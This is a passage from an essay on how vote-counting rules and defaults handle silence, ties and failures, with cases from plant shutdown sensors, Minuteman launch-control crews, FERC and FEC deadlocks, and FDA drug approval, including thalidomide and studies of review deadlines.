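A halt-by-any rule works only if stopping is safe. Lundteigen and Rausand mention cases where an unneeded activation can be dangerous, such as an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, or a valve that closes without warning on the outlet of a vessel that separates oil and gas. An airbag should stay uninflated when it loses power, even though it then offers no protection in a crash.

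### When one of three sensors fails

If one sensor in a two-out-of-three system fails and nobody intervenes, the effect depends on how it failed. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a switch stuck open counts as a permanent vote to stop. Either of the two working sensors can then shut the plant down, so the system has become one-out-of-two. If the switch is stuck closed, both working sensors must vote to stop, and the system has become two-out-of-two.

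Operators who know about the fault can instead choose how to respond. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* compares the options during a repair. If the system stays at two-out-of-two, its chance of missing an emergency rises to 2% in the running example, fifty times the normal figure. If the operators reset it to one-out-of-two, the chance drops to 0.013%, lower than before the fault. The reset adds roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of a false shutdown during a 72-hour repair, which is usually worth accepting. If a second sensor fails, the operators can run the plant on the third alone or stop it until the repair is finished.

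For quick repairs, the choice makes little difference to the yearly average. Leaving the system at two-out-of-two for 72 hours whenever a sensor fails adds about 0.001 percentage points to the normal 0.04%. The danger comes from long repairs and from switching off the whole group of sensors to fix one. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, repairs to a one-out-of-two pair take a month. If the plant keeps running with both sensors disconnected during every repair, the repairs add 57 times as much to the probability of failure as all the hidden faults do.

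A failed sensor in a shutdown system is like a missing approver. Plant designers can decide in advance how to count the missing vote, and they can choose a stricter rule for the period when they have less information. A committee that keeps its usual threshold after losing a member may become more permissive without deciding to.

The voting mechanism can also fail. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down after one of its three controllers failed, although a two-out-of-three system should survive a single failure. It survives only if the controllers stay synchronised and communicate reliably. If they do not, the system cannot hold a valid vote and is designed to shut the machine down.

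### Two crews to launch a missile

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in underground silos. A launch without orders would be a catastrophe, but the missiles can deter an attack only if they would launch when ordered. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* quotes Air Force officers who use *nuclear surety* for preventing launches without orders and *positive control* for ensuring that ordered launches happen. Only the president can order a launch.

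Two officers wait for a launch order in each underground control centre. At Cold War sites in South Dakota, each officer put a padlock on the box that held the launch keys, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*. The officers had to turn the keys together, and the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Within a crew, this is a proceed-by-all rule, because either officer can prevent the crew from voting to launch by doing nothing.

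Besides one crew's vote, a launch normally requires a second vote from another control centre or an airborne command centre. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an Air Force code controller told Wiese. One crew also can't block a launch by refusing, because a different crew can supply the missing vote.

Requiring votes from any two control centres helps an ordered launch go ahead after an attack while guarding against an unauthorised one. A squadron has five centres, each of which can command all fifty of its missiles. Suppose an attack leaves each centre with an even chance of being able to vote. An ordered launch would then go ahead 81% of the time, compared with 25% if two particular centres had to agree. Now suppose that each crew has a one in a thousand chance of attempting a launch without orders. The chance that at least two crews do so is about 1 in 100,000. If one vote were enough,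 the chance of an unauthorised launch would be about 1 in 200.

The second calculation assumes that crews go wrong independently, which would not be true if they conspired. The Air Force also screens and monitors everyone with access to the weapons. Wiese reports that this programme is meant to weed out both people who might launch without orders and those who might refuse an order to launch.

The votes also don't protect against a mistaken order, because the crews' procedures test whether an order is genuine, and a genuine order can be based on a false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* recounts that in November 1979, a technician put a training tape of a Soviet attack into a working warning computer, and missile crews went to their highest alert. If the president had ordered a launch, every crew would have received the same authentic message.

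### Inhibiting a launch, and overriding the inhibition

A control centre can also try to inhibit a launch, but this stop authority is not final, because several centres can override it if the launch is authorised. If a single crew's inhibition were final, one disloyal or mistaken crew could disable a whole squadron. The override lets the other crews settle the dispute within minutes, without waiting for a higher commander.

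Because the override lets several crews outvote one, rogue crews might outvote a loyal one. The system therefore needs something other than the number of votes to distinguish an authorised launch from an unauthorised one.

Before the Minuteman missiles entered service, the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) recommended a separate system that would keep each missile disabled until an enable order arrived over the main alert network. The study committee also wanted a barrier to stop the two officers from seeing each other during a launch, presumably to make their decisions more independent. It suggested studying how much safety would improve if more people, perhaps at other locations, took part in critical steps.

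For years, however, the crews already had the code needed to enable the missiles. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. The Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 supports Blair's claim that the crews had the code, whatever its digits were. According to that history, the command removed the enable code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability." From then on, the code came with the launch order, so two crews that agreed to launch without an order would not have it.

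The change was made partly to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near the weapons or their controls. Blair says that crews had been breaking this rule all along by sleeping on duty. The code therefore made up for a two-person rule that crews had only partly followed.

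Stopping an accidental launch is harder. A 1962 crew manual quoted by Blair describes an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had been met and one more fault could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, according to Blair, the only option left was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

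### What silence does in a missile field

A missile crew that sends no vote may have decided not to launch, or it may be dead. Crews have to answer a prompt every six hours, though another control centre can also answer it. If no reply comes within ten minutes, the missiles start monitoring for a launch command from an airborne command post, which is not routinely in the air. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the missiles do not launch on their own. The crew's silence therefore lets someone else give the command, but does not count as a vote for or against a launch.

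The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same problem. A 1993 *New York Times* story described it as automatic once officials had switched it on. In the journalist David Hoffman's account, a leader who was unsure whether an attack was real could activate the system, and if the leadership then died in an attack, three duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. The leadership's silence counts toward the decision to launch in the *Times* account, but only passes that decision to the officers in Hoffman's.

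When nobody votes, a plant shuts down and a missile stays unlaunched. Operators can restart a plant that stops by mistake, so its designers can treat every broken wire as a vote to stop. A crew cannot recall a launched missile or make it self-destruct, so a lack of votes must never cause a launch. But a failure to launch may also be permanent, because the attack that kept the crews from voting could destroy the missiles too. The Air Force therefore keeps "no launch" as the default and provides several routes for an authorised order to get through.

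In October 2010, a control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes because of a badly installed circuit card. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reported the Air Force's assurance that the public was never in danger. Blair, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, was more worried because the launch centres had lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. The fault exposed a weakness in the inhibit arrangement, which is that the command has to travel over the line. A broken line can therefore leave a launch centre unable to stop a launch, whereas in a fail-safe plant it stops the process.

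Making the missiles disable themselves whenever they lost contact would solve that problem, but an enemy could then disarm them by cutting cables or destroying the control centres. Plant designers can treat silence as an objection because they expect most broken wires to be accidents, whereas missile designers have to assume that someone may cause the silence to get the default outcome.

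## The US energy regulator, where a tied vote approves

An American electric utility can also gain when its regulator deadlocks. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. It has up to five members, needs three for a quorum, and acts only by a majority of those present. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility that wants to change its rates, or the rules that affect them, must file the change with 60 days' notice. FERC can reject the change if it is not "just and reasonable," or suspend it for up to five months and hold a hearing. If the 60 days run out without an order, as can happen when the vote is tied, the change takes effect.

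This is tacit approval, but a single objection cannot prevent it the way it could under a halt-by-any rule. Three commissioners must object if four or five are voting, and two must object if only three are voting. A two-two split therefore has the same effect as a vote to approve.

A single vacancy can make false approvals much more common. Suppose each commissioner independently objects to an unjustified filing with probability 0.8. About 6% of such filings would get past five commissioners, 18% past four, and 10% past three, so a second vacancy would reverse more than half of the increase caused by the first. Commissioners who vote with their parties are not independent, however, and a commission with two members from each party could tie on every filing that divides the parties.

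Section 206 of the Act lets FERC review rates already in force, either on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. Under section 205 the utility must show that its new rate is lawful, but under section 206 whoever challenges an existing rate must show that it is unlawful, as FERC's *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2015) explains. FERC can replace the rate only after a majority finds it unlawful. No deadline grants the complaint if FERC fails to act, so a tie leaves the rate in place. A utility can therefore benefit from two successive ties, one that lets its new rate take effect and another that keeps it in force.

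### New England, 2014

ISO New England, the non-profit company that runs the region's power markets, holds a yearly auction in which generators promise to have capacity available three years later. Shortly before the February 2014 auction, the owners of several plants, including Brayton Point in Massachusetts, sought to retire them, turning an expected surplus into a shortage of more than 1,000 megawatts. Too few sellers were competing, so administrative pricing rules applied. Capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion in one year, according to *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit ruling that ended the dispute. The consumer group Public Citizen and officials from Connecticut suspected that Brayton Point's owners had withdrawn the plant to push up the price.

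ISO New England filed the results on 28 February and asked for them to take effect on 28 June. On 27 June, FERC told it that the filing was deficient and requested more information. ISO New England answered on 17 July, and a new 60-day period began. FERC had only four members at the time. Two would have accepted the rates and two wanted a hearing, so the rates took effect in September.

On the day FERC announced the deadlock, the commissioners voted unanimously to require stronger checks on some sellers in future auctions. FERC's enforcement office had also looked into the closure of Brayton Point and found a credible reason for it. The next auction produced even higher prices in Connecticut, $9.55 per kilowatt per month for existing plants compared with $7.03, and FERC accepted them unanimously. High prices alone were therefore weak evidence of manipulation. But the enforcement office had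 worked in private, and customers never got the public hearing that half the commission thought they should have.

Public Citizen and Connecticut asked FERC to reconsider. Its secretary replied that there was no order to reconsider, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. The judges reasoned that FERC can act only by majority, so it had not acted, and the secretary's notice only reported the statute's effect. Under a law on tribal casinos, by contrast, an agreement that the government ignores for 45 days takes effect only as far as it is lawful. A court can enforce that limit, and the judges found no equivalent in the Power Act. They admitted that the result left them without jurisdiction in "what may be the hardest cases" and said that only Congress could fix it.

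The challengers could still file a complaint under section 206, but they would carry the burden of proof, possibly under a stricter test. The law firm Steptoe questioned whether such a complaint would escape the same deadlock in *DC Circuit Court Ties Its Hands in Case of FERC Deadlock*. In *Court Ruling on FERC Market Manipulation Case Disappointing*, Public Citizen's lawyer, Nelson (2016), complained that consumers were stuck with the increase.

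### An order that nobody issued

Congress responded in 2018 with section 205(g), which kept approval as the default but allowed challenges to it. If the 60 days expire because the commissioners are split two against two, or because FERC lacks a quorum, the failure to act counts as an order accepting the change. Anyone the order harms can ask FERC to reconsider and, if the deadlock lasts another 30 days, go to court. Each commissioner must also explain their views in writing on the record.

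The amendment's first real test was a filing by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 50 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM's capacity auction sets a minimum price for some offers. This is meant to stop large buyers from offering their own plants' capacity below cost to lower the price they pay for the rest. In 2019, FERC voted two to one to extend the minimum to plants that could receive state subsidies. PJM concluded that this shut out many nuclear and renewable plants and made customers pay for capacity they did not need. In July 2021, PJM filed a much narrower rule, which took effect in September after FERC's four members split two to two.

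American courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. They ask whether those reasons are sensible and fit the evidence, and they try not to substitute their own judgment. After a two-two tie, the commissioners on each side have reasons for their votes, but the agency as a body has none.

Several parties sued over PJM's new rule and disagreed about what a court should do when the agency had given no reasons. Two groups of power generators argued that an order without agency reasons is always arbitrary, so the court had to strike it down. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit answered that anyone could then undo a tacit approval just by suing, which would make the default in section 205 pointless. Regulators from Ohio and Pennsylvania wanted the court to decide for itself whether the rule was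 just and reasonable. The court refused because Congress had given that job to FERC and had not provided a different standard for ties.

The court treated the 86-page statement of the two commissioners who favoured the change, Richard Glick and Allison Clements, as the agency's reasons. It read the statement alongside the opponents' statements and the rest of the record, and gave it the same deference as a majority's order. Glick and Clements estimated, among other things, that ignoring state-supported plants could cost consumers $3.4 billion by 2030. The court found their reasoning adequate and upheld the rule.

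James Danly, one of the two commissioners who had voted no, had objected to this approach before the ruling. Danly (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*, protested that FERC's lawyers had filed a brief presenting the views of Glick and Clements as the commission's own. He thought the lawyers should have explained how the statute worked, attached the commissioners' statements and taken no side. He also thought the approach the court later took would let a minority overturn what a majority had decided in 2019.

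The complaint about the brief seems fair, since half of the commission disagreed with it. The complaint about minorities is weaker. As the Third Circuit pointed out, two votes are a majority when only three commissioners sit, and the 2019 order had itself passed with two. Danly's position would also leave courts unable to uphold any tied decision, however good its reasons. Still, the solution is a bit of a fiction, because judges defer to an agency for its expertise, and here the experts were evenly divided.

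Ohio asked the Supreme Court to intervene. FERC replied in its May 2024 *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* that only two other appeals had involved similar circumstances since 2018. One of them arose because FERC had lacked a quorum. Once it regained one, FERC asked the court to return the case and issued a majority order, so the judges had an ordinary agency explanation to review. The Supreme Court did not take Ohio's case, so the Third Circuit's ruling stands, but that ruling left open what should happen if a lone commissioner's statement were the only explanation for a rate.

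### Restarting the clock

FERC's other tie in 2021 was over the Southeast Energy Exchange Market (SEEM), an automated platform on which utilities trade power in 15-minute blocks, using spare transmission capacity for free. Southern Company filed the plan on behalf of a group that included Duke Energy and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The group asked for approval by mid-May. FERC's staff sent two deficiency letters, the kind of request for more information that had delayed the New England case, and each of the group's answers started a new 60-day period.

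| Date in 2021 | What happened | FERC's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Utilities file the plan and allow 90 days | 12 May |
| 4 May | Staff send the first letter | |
| 7 June | Utilities answer | 6 August |
| 6 August | Staff send the second letter | |
| 11 August | Utilities answer | 11 October |
| 12 October | The plan takes effect after a two-two split | |

Danly voted for SEEM, but in a statement that FERC published he accused the staff, who work under the chairman, of using the letters to get around the statutory deadline. He conceded that the first letter, about market power and manipulation, might have been legitimate. In the second, he wrote, the staff asked three questions that the utilities had already answered, and even cited the page that contained one of the answers. Danly acknowledged that chairmen had used such letters for years and that he had used them sparingly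 himself. But he compared them to another FERC delaying practice, involving requests for rehearing, that a court had already condemned.

The first letter had some merit, because it led the utilities to offer FERC weekly data that would help its staff spot manipulation (Willson, 2021, *FERC deadlock may shift renewables' future in South*). The second letter is harder to defend if Danly's account of it is right. The D.C. Circuit later mentioned both resets without deciding whether they were lawful.

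A deficiency letter does not need a vote, so a chairman who lacks the majority to reject a filing can still have the staff delay it, at least until the utility replies. The delay can also change which commissioners vote. FERC had five members until Neil Chatterjee left at the end of August 2021. If the deadline had stayed at 6 August, five commissioners could have voted on SEEM and one side would have won. The second letter moved the deadline past his departure, when a tie was possible.

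The commissioners disagreed about how much the tie had approved. The plan consisted of 12 related filings, but FERC's notice listed only eight as having taken effect. The other four carried the effective date 31 December 9998, a placeholder that FERC's filing guide required when the real date was unknown. Glick, the chairman, argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to them. Danly replied that on this reading FERC had given itself up to 7,977 years to act. FERC approved the four filings in November, in a vote that the American Public Power Association reported as three to one.

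### SEEM in court

Opponents of SEEM asked FERC to reconsider the tied decision, and FERC rejected their request as two days late. Such requests are due within 30 days, but the start date was unclear because FERC had issued no order. FERC counted from 11 October, which it took to be its own deadline to act. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit noted that 11 October was Columbus Day, so FERC's deadline moved to 12 October. Thirty days later was Veterans Day, so the opponents' deadline moved to 12 November, the day they had filed.

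The court sent the tied decision back to FERC but left it in force. It cancelled the November orders, even though a majority had supported them. The court found that FERC had not adequately explained why the platform's design should exclude 65 existing trading partners outside the region, or why free transmission across several networks was not a discount. A discount would have made SEEM a "loose power pool" and required it to open its membership. One of the three judges thought FERC's explanations were adequate.

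FERC then asked for comments on both questions, Utility Dive reported. Clements dissented because she thought the ruling left only one reasonable answer, that SEEM was a loose power pool and broke the membership rules. FERC eventually decided the opposite, finding no discount and calling the geographic limit a reasonable technical requirement, according to Utility Dive. Southern Company's *FERC Unanimously Affirms SEEM, Strengthening the Southeast Energy Market* (2025) reports that the March 2025 vote was unanimous. By then Mark Christie was the only one of the four original commissioners still at FERC. Members had been trading on SEEM since November 2022, more than two years before a majority settled whether the platform met the rules.

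The default may also have discouraged compromise, since the commissioners who favoured a filing could simply wait. Glick wrote that much of the SEEM plan arguably met the legal standard, but he voted no, largely because of a clause that would make it harder for FERC to change the agreement later. Six weeks after the tie, the utilities filed amendments that narrowed the clause, and FERC approved them unanimously. Christie voted against PJM's new auction rule but agreed that the old one was unsustainable. In both cases, a somewhat different plan might have won a third vote.

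### A tie at the election regulator

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three of them. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so if the commission splits three-three, the complaint is dismissed. In the 2016 case, the D.C. Circuit observed that ties are rather unusual at most agencies but that Congress had set up the FEC in a way that would regularly produce them. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, counted ties in about 30% of the substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2016, up from about 3% in 2006.

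Courts could review tied votes at the FEC long before they could review FERC's. Campaign finance law expressly lets people sue if the FEC dismisses their complaint or fails to act on it. The commissioners who voted against investigating have to explain why, and judges treat their explanation as the agency's. Section 205(g) closely follows this arrangement, which does not cover every FEC tie. In 2012, a federal court declined to review a split over whether certain advertisements counted as election communications, because the tie had not dismissed a complaint and showed only that the FEC could not decide.

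In May 2025, departures left the FEC with three members, one too few for a quorum. It could then neither open investigations nor dismiss complaints, so new cases stalled. If a utility files a new rate while FERC lacks a quorum, however, the rate still takes effect after 60 days.

A tied vote approves at FERC and blocks at the FEC, but it benefits the private party in both cases, since the utility may charge its new rate and the campaign avoids an investigation. The effects differ because the FEC needs votes to open its own investigation, while FERC needs a majority to stop a rate the utility has already decided to charge.

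### Who should win a tie?

The best argument for FERC's default is that keeping the old rate can also do harm. If ties blocked rate changes, two commissioners out of four could stop a price cut as easily as a price rise, and a president who left seats empty could freeze rates across the country. The tie in New England approved a large increase, but the tie in PJM's case removed a rule that critics said was making electricity more expensive. A majority can also correct a bad rate later under section 206, but it cannot undo the harm from a bad drug, and Congress has ended tacit approval for drugs.

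However, with a tied vote the utility doesn't have to persuade a majority that its rate is fair, and customers have to prove afterwards that it is unfair. Utilities also choose when to file, so they could wait for a vacancy that makes a tie more likely.

One possible compromise is the five-month suspension with a hearing, which the Power Act already allows if a majority votes for it. If a tie also triggered it, New England's customers would have had their hearing in 2014. The delay would not have cost the generators any revenue, because nobody was due to pay the new rates until June 2017, but companies deciding whether to build plants would have waited longer to learn what price they would get. But any two of four commissioners could then delay every filing they disliked.

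At the FEC, the four-vote requirement keeps a party with three commissioners from using investigations to harass its rivals. It also lets a party protect its own candidates, who may break the rules more freely if they expect a tie. Judicial review helps less here than in an electricity case, because the election will usually be over before a court rules.

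## US drug approval and the end of approval by silence

From 1938 to 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let a deadline pass, much as a new electricity rate can take effect at FERC. After a medicine dissolved in a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under section 505 of the 1938 Act (republished by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government intervened.

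FDA could postpone that date by written notice, but to no later than 180 days after filing. To refuse an application, it had to offer the company a hearing, find that the drug was unsafe or the evidence inadequate, and issue an order before the application took effect. The company could then challenge the order in court.

The law put the burden of proof on the company, since FDA could refuse a drug if it had too little information to judge its safety. The deadline still shifted much of the work to FDA, because a drug went through if the reviewer did nothing, and a reviewer who wanted to stop it had to prepare for a hearing.

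### Thalidomide and the incomplete application

In September 1960, the drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she worked with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and another pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, each from a separate department. Because the Act required evidence about the drug's ingredients and manufacture as well as its effects, a serious gap in the evidence in any reviewer's field could hold up the application.

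Barbara Moulton, a doctor who had resigned from FDA earlier in 1960, told Kelsey that she could call the application incomplete instead of approving or rejecting the drug. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that Kelsey did so on 10 November, as her 60 days were running out. Her letter listed unfinished animal and human studies, missing evidence on long-term safety, and inconsistencies. A new 60-day period then began. The Act did not describe this option, but it counted the 60 days from filing, and FDA could argue that a company had not properly filed an application that lacked required evidence.

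Merrell sent more material, and Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. The FDA historian John Swann told WTOP that the clock restarted several times (*She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024). Early in 1961, she read in a British medical journal that some long-term users had developed nerve damage, and she later asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. A Merrell executive pressed her with calls, letters and visits, and the company complained to her superiors, who did not overrule her.

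By November 1961, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it came off the German market. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The drug harmed an estimated 10,000 babies in more than 40 countries, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported.

The formal power to postpone would not have been enough to keep thalidomide off the market. The 180 days would have run out in March 1961, eight months before the German withdrawal, and FDA would then have had to formally refuse the application. It might have won a hearing by arguing that the evidence was inadequate, but it did not yet know about the birth defects. Kelsey's repeated requests for more evidence avoided a formal refusal and hearing. They worked like FERC's deficiency letters, and they were justified because Merrell had not supplied the evidence.

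Warsh (2018) objects to the popular story of one woman alone against a company, because Kelsey belonged to a team that applied new professional standards. That is fair, but under the rule someone still had to act to keep the drug off the market. If the team had missed a deadline, thalidomide could have gone on sale without anyone at FDA deciding that it was safe.

### Congress requires a yes

In October 1962, the U.S. Congress required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and it ended approval by default. The 1938 Act had allowed companies to sell a new drug once its application was in effect, but the amended law made them wait for FDA to approve the application. FDA had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market if FDA missed that deadline.

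Under a transitional clause on FDA's website, every drug application in effect the day before the new law counted as approved, including those that had taken effect through FDA's silence. Congress did, however, give FDA power to review the drugs' effectiveness later.

An article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute (2024), disputes that the 1962 rules would have stopped thalidomide. It quotes two drug researchers who argue that tests on the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the problem and that an average application included too few births to show it. They may be right about the tests, but their argument concerns the evidence companies had to supply, not the default. Kelsey delayed the drug until doctors abroad discovered the birth defects, which she had not found from Merrell's data. Under the new default, she could have done so without having to find another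 reason every 60 days. A reviewer who was satisfied with the file would have approved the drug under either rule.

### Why a trial can begin without an answer

The 1938 Act required permission for sales but left a large gap by letting companies give unapproved drugs to qualified experts for research. While Kelsey was holding up the application, Merrell used this exemption to send about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. FDA later counted at least 17 affected births in the United States, some of them from tablets obtained abroad.

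Congress responded in 1962 by giving FDA more control over trials, but trials can still start without its explicit approval. Under the U.S. Code, a company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after FDA receives its plan and safety data, unless FDA imposes a *clinical hold*. FDA can also impose a hold after a trial has begun. It must give written reasons for a hold, such as an unreasonable risk to participants.

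A company can ask FDA to lift the hold, and FDA must answer within 30 days. Although a trial can start without a response from FDA, FDA's regulations allow it to resume after a hold only once FDA tells the company that it may. The hold therefore remains if FDA misses the deadline.

The agency probably uses opposite defaults for trials and sales because trials are smaller and easier to stop. A first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, whom doctors watch closely. A marketed drug may reach millions, and its dangers can take years to appear. In a study by Downing and colleagues (2017, summarised in a BMJ blog), 71 of 222 new drugs later had a safety problem serious enough for a warning, an alert or a withdrawal. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

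Scale is a weaker explanation than it looks. More patients multiply the benefits of a good drug as well as the harm from a bad one, so scale need not change the ratio that determines how to treat silence. The law also doesn't follow scale closely. Once a drug has an active file at FDA, the company can start a later trial with thousands of people as soon as it has submitted the plan and an ethics board has approved it, but a drug for a disease with only a few hundred patients needs FDA's explicit approval before it goes on sale.

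Reversibility is a better explanation, although stopping a drug does not help the people it has already injured. In a London trial in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after their first dose, and in 2016 a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes. British and French regulators had explicitly authorised these trials, so requiring explicit approval would not have prevented either disaster. But doctors could stop giving the drug as soon as they recognised the danger, whereas many more people may take a marketed drug before anyone notices a pattern of harm.

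Another reason FDA's silence can count as approval for a trial is that it is never the only approval, since an ethics board must approve the trial and participants normally have to give informed consent. Wrongly blocking a trial also does more harm than wrongly blocking a sale, because the trial produces the evidence FDA will need to judge the drug. By the time a company applies to sell the drug, FDA can ask for that evidence before approving it.

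### Deadlines that do not approve anything

The 1962 default made slow reviews more harmful to patients and companies. In 1992, Congress allowed FDA to charge drug companies fees, and FDA agreed to decide most applications within fixed periods. The deadline was six months for the most urgent drugs and 12 months, later 10, for standard drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average approval times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

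FDA promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, but no law forces it to, and a drug stays off the market if its review runs late. FDA risks losing fee income and angering Congress if it misses the deadlines. It can meet a deadline by declining to approve a drug in its present form, so the rule does not formally favour approval, but time pressure may still change the decision.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later received a *black-box warning*, the most serious warning on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

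FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official said at a conference that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before their deadlines. Carpenter acknowledged errors, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

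The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings could change the gap substantially. The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently, because only 28% of the drugs in the corrected study counted as approved near the deadline.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining when FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and those still awaiting approval were about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months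 to 10, their peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

The researchers then compared the safety of 337 drugs, setting those approved in the last two months before the deadline against those approved earlier or later. They adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the year, the drug's priority status and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. The table gives estimated odds ratios, except for safety alerts, where it gives the estimated ratio of alerts per drug. The approximate 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

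| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide because serious events were rare. The estimates are compatible with a modest increase in withdrawals or an enormous one.

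Carpenter and colleagues suspected that rushing caused harm late in the review, when FDA settles the warnings on the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained about rushing to finish labels. FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee about drugs under the deadline system than about earlier ones. But among drugs under that system, there was weaker evidence that those approved near the deadline received less outside advice.

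The study could not randomly assign drugs to approval dates, so drugs that FDA finished reviewing just before the deadline may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious differences of this kind and contained several data errors. After they corrected the data and accounted for other explanations, the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at FDA, the agency under criticism, but that does not make the corrections wrong. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals is much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe.

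Later studies make it harder to dismiss the safety concern entirely. Downing and colleagues, using a different set of drugs, found about 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved within 60 days of a deadline as among other drugs. But drugs that FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events than the rest. FDA may finish a review quickly when the evidence is clear and decide at the last moment when reviewers still have doubts.

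### The December rush

Reviewers also seem to respond to dates that have no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 15% of American approvals came in December, almost twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly. The surge was larger abroad. American approvals also rose before Thanksgiving, while approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before the Lunar New Year. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an annual quota would not explain the December surge.

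Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies were submitting weaker applications when the decisions would be due in December. December drugs were also no more novel than others. They had even more adverse effects when an unusually large share of the year's approvals fell in December, which fits the idea that reviewers were rushing to finish pending applications.

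Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers approve drugs instead of turning them down because the number of approvals is visible immediately, while the harm from an approved drug may take years to appear and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also protest against rejections. If that explanation is right, the pressures on reviewers can favour approval even when the legal default does not.

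The researchers roughly estimated the harm. The United States and the EU together approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 reported adverse effects. An extra 20% comes to roughly 18,500 reports a year. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involved deaths, which gives about 1,400 extra deaths. Other assumptions raised the estimate to as many as 9,000.

These figures are uncertain because doctors and patients report only some adverse effects, and a report does not prove that the drug was responsible. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried review could help more patients than it harms. But that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, rather than only before a holiday. They propose, among other things, a "holding tank," in which regulators would re-examine a drug approved during a rush before it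 goes on sale. This would keep the deadline but add a restartable pause between the decision and any harm.

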